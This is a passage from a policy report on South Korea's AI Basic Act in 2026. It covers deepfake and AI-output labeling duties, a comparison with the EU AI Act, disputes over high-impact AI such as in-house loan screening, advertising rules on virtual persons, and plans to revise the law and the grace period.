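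The decree is slightly looser than the guideline because it lets operators disclose a deepfake in a way that users can easily check by sight, by hearing or with software. A company might argue in court that this permits a machine-readable label. The argument looks weak, since the Act requires users to be able to recognize the deepfake clearly, and most users would not think to check with software.

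The category may also be wider than the word "deepfake" suggests. Article 31(3) refers to virtual sounds, images and videos that are hard to distinguish from reality, without mentioning real people, so under this wording a realistic image of an imaginary street would qualify. A company whose tool makes both cartoons and realistic images would have to sort them automatically, with some errors, or put a visible logo on everything. The logo will be the cheaper and safer choice for many image generators, even though the ministry permits invisible labels for most other output.

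Asia Business Daily reported that clear labels on deepfakes are mandatory "without exception". If a deepfake is an artistic or creative work, or part of one, the Act still requires disclosure but lets the operator make it in a way that does not spoil the work's exhibition or enjoyment. According to Shin & Kim, the operator can show the notice at a different time from the main content or use an invisible label. A film could thus carry the notice in its credits.

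This allowance is hard to use because the people who make the art usually have no labeling duty. The film company is a user, so the duty belongs to the company that supplied the AI tool. That supplier often cannot know whether a realistic clip will end up in a film, an advertisement or a hoax. A supplier that works only with film studios can reasonably assume that its output is for creative work, but the California company cannot assume this because its service is open to everyone.

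### When no notice or label is necessary

According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the decree lifts some or all of the notice and labeling duties when the use of AI is obvious from the name of the product or service, the text on the screen, the outside of the product or the output itself. It also does so when a company uses AI only for its own internal work. The minister can add further exceptions by public notice.

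If the California company called its service "AI Picture Maker", it could probably do without a separate advance notice. But it would be unwise to rely on the name and leave the downloaded fox unlabeled. The exported file may reach people who have never seen the service, and the picture isn't obviously AI-made, since an illustrator could have drawn the same fox.

정 reports that companies have found few examples of how the ministry applies the exception for obvious use, and argues that they will therefore label more than they need to. It is also unclear whether a work counts as AI-generated if a person writes a report and AI corrects a few sentences, or if a person designs a poster and AI fills in the background. 정 raises the same doubt about machine translation and about software that reads books aloud to blind people, because these convert existing material into another form. The ministry's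 lenient rule for writing software solves part of the problem, but only while the document stays inside the service.

### What changed after the September 2025 draft

The main change from the draft decree is that the final decree permits invisible labels only with at least one notice in text or speech. The draft let companies label output in a form that either people or machines could read, according to CCIA (2025). Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* gives the same account and adds that invisible watermarks were acceptable. Neither source mentions a further notice to the user.

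Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), however, describes the draft guideline as requiring labels that both people and machines could read. The firm may have condensed a passage that presented the two as alternatives, or the draft guideline may have been stricter than the draft decree. If the guideline was stricter, the decree would have prevailed, because a guideline cannot add to it. The final rule was therefore stricter for companies than the draft decree, which is unusual in a package the ministry had promoted as minimum regulation.

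According to Park, the chair of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee directed the ministry to put the added notice in the decree. Park sees no sound reason for it, since the people who receive it already know that they are using AI. This criticism is persuasive when the recipient is the person who typed the request. The notice has some use when someone else downloads the file, for instance from a shared workspace, but it does little for members of the public who might come across the image.

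The Act's wording also created problems for the ministry. Article 31 requires operators to inform users, but a deepfake is more likely to deceive someone who has never used the tool. The article also does not specify the technical form of a label. According to Park, the ministry distinguished output inside a service from exported output to reduce these problems. Bae, Kim & Lee's summary of the September draft does not mention this distinction, though it refers to examples of labels on final output. The draft already contained the exceptions for obvious and internal use and the requirement that users be able to recognize deepfakes clearly.

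Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry defended the final rules as "a minimum safety measure" against deepfake misuse and as part of a global trend. The ministry promised to refine the guideline with industry during the grace period.

### Who must mark the output in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider of a generative AI system to mark the system's output in a machine-readable form, and the deployer to disclose deepfakes to the people who see them. The EU defines "deployer" differently from Korea, as anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

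The difference matters most for a professional YouTuber who publishes a realistic AI video of the mayor. Under EU law, the YouTuber is a deployer and must disclose that the video is artificial. Under the Korean Act, the same person is a user and has no such duty, so viewers depend on the label that the toolmaker applied. The EU also makes an allowance for artistic works, but its allowance benefits the filmmaker, who has to make the disclosure and knows what the clip is for.

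The EU rules carry much larger penalties than Korea's, with fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to *EU, 챗봇·딥페이크에 'AI 생성' 표시 의무* (류, 2026). *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026) found that people in the Korean industry expected little additional effect at home, where the AI Basic Act already applied, but thought companies expanding abroad needed to prepare. A visible logo would satisfy the Korean guideline, but a Korean image service with European customers cannot rely on the logo alone.

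*EU, AI법 투명성 구체화* (김, 2026) reports that the start of the EU rules also prompted calls for South Korea to specify who is responsible when AI is developed, operated and distributed. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to apply machine-readable labels and deployers to apply visible ones. This division resembles the EU's, but the bill uses the Korean definition of a deployer, so the YouTuber would still not have to disclose anything.

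## Disputes over the guidelines and plans to revise the law, February to December 2026

By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online inquiries about the Act. Of these, 212 (46%) concerned transparency and 117 (25%) concerned high-impact status, according to 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*. Transparency was likely to draw the most inquiries because it affects far more companies. Relatively few companies sell software that could be high-impact, so 117 inquiries is a large number for that group.

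The counts show which rules puzzled the companies that asked. They do not show whether the answers helped or how many companies were confused, since one company can send several questions and a startup that has never heard of the Act will send none. In July, Yonhap's *AI기본법 후속 개정안 시행* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how much AI they could use before they had to label the result, or whether the same rule applied after a person had edited or checked it.

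### The bank that "provides" no AI

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised a more serious problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026) reports Kang's warning that a bank that builds a model to screen loan applications, and uses it only internally, could argue that it provides customers with loans rather than AI and is therefore neither a developer nor a deployer. If that argument held, the bank would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and applicants who did not know this would find it harder to contest the result.

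This gap is wider than the one civil-society groups criticized in 2025. The seller has duties when a bank buys its screening software, but nobody has those duties if the bank builds the software itself and its argument succeeds. The largest banks would benefit most because they can best afford to build their own models.

Kang did not accept the bank's argument and wanted the law to rule it out. The Act already supports a reasonable counterargument, since it names loan screening as an example of a high-impact field, and lawmakers are unlikely to have meant only software that banks buy from others. However, the bank could cite the decree's exception for internal work, and a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, advises that internal use alone does not make a company a deployer.

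However, the example in that column is employees using a chatbot to summarize documents, which, unlike refusing a loan, decides nothing about anyone outside the company. The ministry could draw this distinction in a guideline, but a court would start from the word "provide" in the Act, so only an amendment would settle the matter.

### Insurance, investment and decisions about employees

Even a company that accepts it is an operator may not know whether its system falls in a listed field. Kang asked whether the field that includes hiring and loan screening also covers software that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically, and how it applies to personnel decisions other than hiring. Kang wanted companies to know this in advance, but did not propose classifying all of these uses as high-impact.

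The case for including insurance pricing is fairly strong, since a high enough premium has the same effect as a refusal. Automated investment is harder to classify. People can lose their savings, but they have usually chosen the service and can stop using it. An employee has less choice about software that assigns shifts or recommends transfers.

A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and other lawmakers would settle the question for employees. According to 안, it would add AI that seriously influences job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management to the high-impact category. It would also cover other people who provide labor. The bill addresses only part of what rights groups said about workplace surveillance in 2025, because it applies to decisions about workers and not to monitoring them.

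Classification is also difficult when staff are involved. Kang pointed out that when an employee consults an AI score before refusing a loan, someone has to establish how much the score affected the refusal. A bank could count how often its staff decide against the score. If they almost never do, the review may be a formality, or the scores may be good. The bank would learn more by giving staff some applications without the score and comparing the decisions.

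Kang reported that some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that may harm consumers but are not high-impact. This is prudent, and it would also let them tighten controls quickly if the ministry or a court later classified a service as high-impact.

### Binding criteria or room for judgment

Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants binding criteria for what counts as a "serious" effect. Sun said people can reach different conclusions depending on their point of view. Because this condition determines who bears the duties, Sun argued, the criteria belong in the Act or a binding decree rather than a ministry notice. Companies could then rely on more than the ministry's opinion, and a rejected job applicant could cite the criteria against the company.

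홍 (2026) reports in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* that Park Ji-yeon, head of the technology, media and telecoms group at Bae, Kim & Lee, agreed that legislation should set out the main criteria in detail but wanted individual authorities to keep some room for judgment. In the hiring example, if a decree made a tool high-impact once it rejected half of all applicants without review, a seller could set it to reject 49%. An authority with some discretion could still look at what happened to the applicants.

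The main criteria probably belong in the decree, because it is binding but the government can amend it without a National Assembly vote. Examples from each sector change faster and can stay in the guideline.

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, urged caution about adding rules merely because someone expects a problem. At the same seminar as Kang, Jeong said lawmakers should first assess how a proposed rule would affect society and the economy. But Jeong also thought the Act did not adequately cover compensation for victims or the division of responsibility between developers and the companies that run AI services. Both questions are harder to settle when an AI agent carries out many steps by itself, because investigators need records to find out which step went wrong.

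### Who should apply the label

On labeling, companies object most to the notice that must accompany a machine-readable label. 조 reports the criticism that this requirement makes invisible watermarks practically unusable. That is an exaggeration for an image service with a download button, where one line of text is enough. The criticism is stronger for a service that sends files automatically to another program and has no screen to show the text. For many companies, the notice at least removes the main appeal of an invisible label, that users never have to see it.

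A legal expert quoted in the same report would move the duty to the companies that develop AI models, because they have the technical means to apply invisible watermarks. BSA argues in its Korean overview *콘텐츠 진위성에 관한 개요* that the company that builds the application should mark the output instead, since the application produces the content and the developer of the underlying model often cannot access it.

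Each view fits a different way of supplying a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add a watermark to every image before sending it. If the developer instead releases the model for others to download, the company running it can switch off or remove many kinds of watermark. A law that put the whole duty on developers would therefore work well for models they run themselves but badly for models that others download and run.

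On 26 July, Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced a bill that would make developers responsible for the machine-readable label and deployers responsible for the visible one. It was under committee review in September. The bill would make responsibilities clearer, but it could also increase them. An operator can now choose a single label for an AI-generated cartoon fox, but the bill would apparently require both. The bill also needs a rule for a company that develops a model and offers it to the public itself.

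In 김's comparison of EU and Korean rules, Jeong Won-jun, a senior research fellow at the law firm Lee & Ko, proposed dividing the work further. Model providers would supply detection tools and technical documents as well as machine-readable marks, and the company running a service would tell people that content is AI-generated when they first see it. Jeong also wanted a safe harbor for companies that follow a government-recognized standard, with a chance for others to prove that their own technology works equally well. This would help small companies in particular if the government also gave them shared labeling tools and model contracts, as experts in the same report suggested.

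Other proposals would exempt minor uses of AI. Kang considered clearer exemptions the most urgent change to the labeling rules and named translation, spelling and grammar corrections, and small style changes. Ahn reports that Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers introduced a bill on 8 July that would exempt simple editing help, such as color correction and background generation.

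Color correction is a good candidate for an exemption, but a new background can change the meaning of a picture. For example, someone could use AI to replace the office behind the mayor of Busan in a real photograph with a flooded subway station. Any exemption for editing should therefore leave the deepfake rule in place.

### Platforms and missing labels

A label that the toolmaker applies correctly may still be gone by the time most people see the picture. BSA considers mandatory visible watermarks unsuitable for AI because people can easily remove them, and it repeats the warning that ITIF gave in 2025 about a false sense of safety. It recommends combining three other tools:

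- A machine-readable watermark sits in the pixels or sound itself, so it can survive when someone deletes the file's metadata.
- Secure metadata records who made the file, with what tool and how they edited it, and carries a digital signature that exposes tampering.
- A digital fingerprint is a code calculated from the content and stored in a database, where software can compare it with a file found online.

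BSA also wants a ban on removing such information without authorization, except where security requires it. The ban would deter companies more than anonymous fraudsters. None of the three tools helps someone who scrolls past a fake photograph without checking it, unless the app displays the result. A visible logo is easy to crop out, but every viewer can see it until then.

Whether AI labels survive therefore depends largely on social networks and streaming services. A platform can delete metadata by compressing an uploaded picture. Park Ji-yeon pointed out that the Act gives such platforms no clear duty to keep labels. Jeong Won-jun proposes requiring platforms and intermediaries to preserve existing marks and information about a file's origin.

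Park Ji-yeon agreed that legislation should make someone responsible but preferred a separate law to an amendment of the AI Basic Act. A separate law makes some sense, because a platform that only carries other people's pictures is not offering AI. A duty to preserve labels would be easier to meet than a duty to find unlabeled AI content, which would require platforms to judge every upload.

### AI-made people in advertisements

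In April 2026, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which enforces the law on misleading advertising, proposed a rule that would cover some people the AI Basic Act does not. Advertisers on social media were increasingly using AI-made figures who looked like real doctors or professors to recommend health supplements, cosmetics and medical services. Advertisers who only use an AI tool have no labeling duty under the AI Basic Act.

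According to Shin & Kim, the commission's draft guidelines on endorsements would add "virtual persons" to the existing categories of consumers, celebrities, experts and organizations. A virtual person is an AI-made figure that is hard to tell from a real person, so a cartoon mascot would not count. A text post would have to disclose the virtual person in its title or at the start. In a photograph or video, a phrase such as "virtual person" would have to appear near the figure the whole time the figure is on screen. This would be stricter than the ministry's rule for deepfake videos, which accepts a logo elsewhere in the picture.

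The draft also warns against invented personal experiences in advertisements. If an AI-generated woman says she took a supplement and felt better, the advertisement may be unfair even with an AI label, because no real person had that experience.

The commission announced the draft on 8 April and took comments until 28 April. Its full session then had to approve the draft before it could take effect. Shin & Kim advised advertisers to check their existing material and to write the disclosure duty into contracts with agencies and influencers. The proposal covers only endorsements, so it would not apply to, for example, a realistic AI-made picture of a hotel room. But it places the duty on the people who decide what the public sees, much as the EU does for deepfakes.

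### What took effect on 21 July

The amendment the National Assembly passed in December 2025 took full effect on 21 July 2026, together with a revised decree. Most of the new provisions support the industry. The labeling and high-impact duties had applied since January, although news reports, including 뉴스토마토's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026), described July as when those rules began in earnest.

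The most important change concerns public procurement. The minister can now certify that a product or service uses AI, and public bodies are to consider certified ones first. From August, sellers with this certification could enter some government supply contracts more easily and earn extra points when bids are assessed. The new rules also let universities, companies and research bodies set up designated AI research institutes. The national and local governments may help disabled people, older people and people on low incomes pay for AI services, and the revision extended this help to jobseekers and women returning to work.

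이 cautions that this certificate is unrelated to the confirmation of high-impact status under Article 33. The two are easy to confuse because the same minister issues both. A company selling an applicant-scoring tool to a government agency could hold a certificate that the tool uses AI and still not know whether the tool is high-impact.

### The ministry's revision plan

The ministry began reviewing the Act at the end of March 2026, two months after it took effect, by forming a study group of about 50 people with separate divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*). This gave civil-society groups, which had complained in December 2025 that the ministry was not listening to them, a formal part in preparing the revision.

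In September, the heads of the divisions joined other experts in a smaller group that turned the discussions into draft articles. The National Information Society Agency, the public body running the drafting, was considering drafting two or more versions of an article where the divisions disagreed sharply. The alternatives would let the National Assembly see the disagreement but leave the hardest choices to lawmakers.

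The study group refined the plan over 49 meetings. According to 홍, its central aim is to revise the definitions of who has duties under the Act. The disputes about in-house loan screening and shared responsibility for labels both come from those definitions. Their outcome will depend on the new wording of "provide" and on whether the duties extend to affected persons as well as users. The ministry scheduled a public hearing on the plan for December. It considered the debate on AI agents too immature for legislation and planned to issue a safety guideline for agents first.

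The plan will compete with many other proposals. 안 counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August alone. They include the bills on labeling and employees, as well as proposals for the state to designate high-risk AI models and for companies to limit what AI agents may do.

On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee tried to set priorities for AI legislation. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties before adding to them. It made an exception for misuse of AI that endangers life, physical safety or basic rights where existing law cannot deal with it. Defense and national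 security, which the Act exempts, may get a separate law.

These principles favor clearer criteria for high-impact AI over a longer list of fields. They are harder to apply to the loan-screening gap. For Kang, closing the gap would clarify the law, but a bank that considers itself outside the Act would see it as a new duty.

### A separate law to protect users

The media commission (방송미디어통신위원회), which regulates broadcasting and online services, is preparing a law that goes further than the AI Basic Act. *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (박, 2026) reported in September that the law would give people the right to refuse AI and to demand an explanation. It would also protect users of AI that is not high-impact. But the law would apply to AI services that companies provide over communications networks, so a bank with an in-house model could repeat its argument that it provides only loans.

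Experts advising the commission presented an outline of an AI user protection law on 30 November (서, 2026, *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*). The law would ban companies from exploiting users' vulnerabilities or obstructing cancellation. It would also limit companion chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence. If an AI agent caused harm by acting without the user's confirmation, the law would presume that the company was negligent. Fines for prohibited conduct would depend on revenue, whereas the AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won.

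Kim Ha-na, a lawyer at the firm Duyul, wanted to extend this approach to people harmed by chatbots. If a teenager died after conversations with one, Kim argued, the family would struggle to prove that the company was at fault and had caused the death. Kim proposed requiring companies to keep records of conversations and let users obtain them, and making the company prove in such cases that it was not responsible. The proposal on records is easier to defend, because without them neither side can show what happened.

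Industry representatives accepted the need to protect users but feared overlapping rules. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the Korean AI company Wrtn Technologies, suggested trying voluntary rules first and legislating where they fail. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that service companies could become liable for features of a model that they cannot change. Under the outline, a company that had taken equivalent measures under another law would not have to repeat them. A new law would still need to be justified, because the strategy committee wants to amend existing laws first.

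### When fines could begin

The grace period was still running in early December 2026, and its one-year minimum ends on 22 January 2027. The ministry promised "at least" a year, so it can extend the period without amending the Act. 홍's account of the revision plan does not mention an extension.

There is a good argument for extending the grace period. The National Assembly is unlikely to pass an amendment within weeks of a December hearing, so if the ministry began to impose fines in late January, it would be enforcing definitions that it was asking lawmakers to change. But an extension would be unfair to companies that had already paid to comply, since they would continue to compete with others that had not. The ministry could reduce that unfairness by ending the grace period for advance notices and deepfake labels, where the duties are fairly clear, and continuing it for high-impact AI.

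The grace period does not protect companies from lawsuits. On 27 November, Yoo Chang-ha, a foreign-qualified lawyer at the Seoul firm LIN, told companies to worry less about a fine of 30 million won than about claims from people harmed by high-impact AI. 이 (2026) reports in *AI 사고, 집단소송으로 번질 수도…CEO가 직접 챙겨야* that the National Assembly was discussing wider use of class actions, which would let many victims sue together. With few court rulings on the Act so far, Yoo expected judges to look at whether a company had done its best to comply, such as by naming someone responsible, checking its systems and keeping written records.
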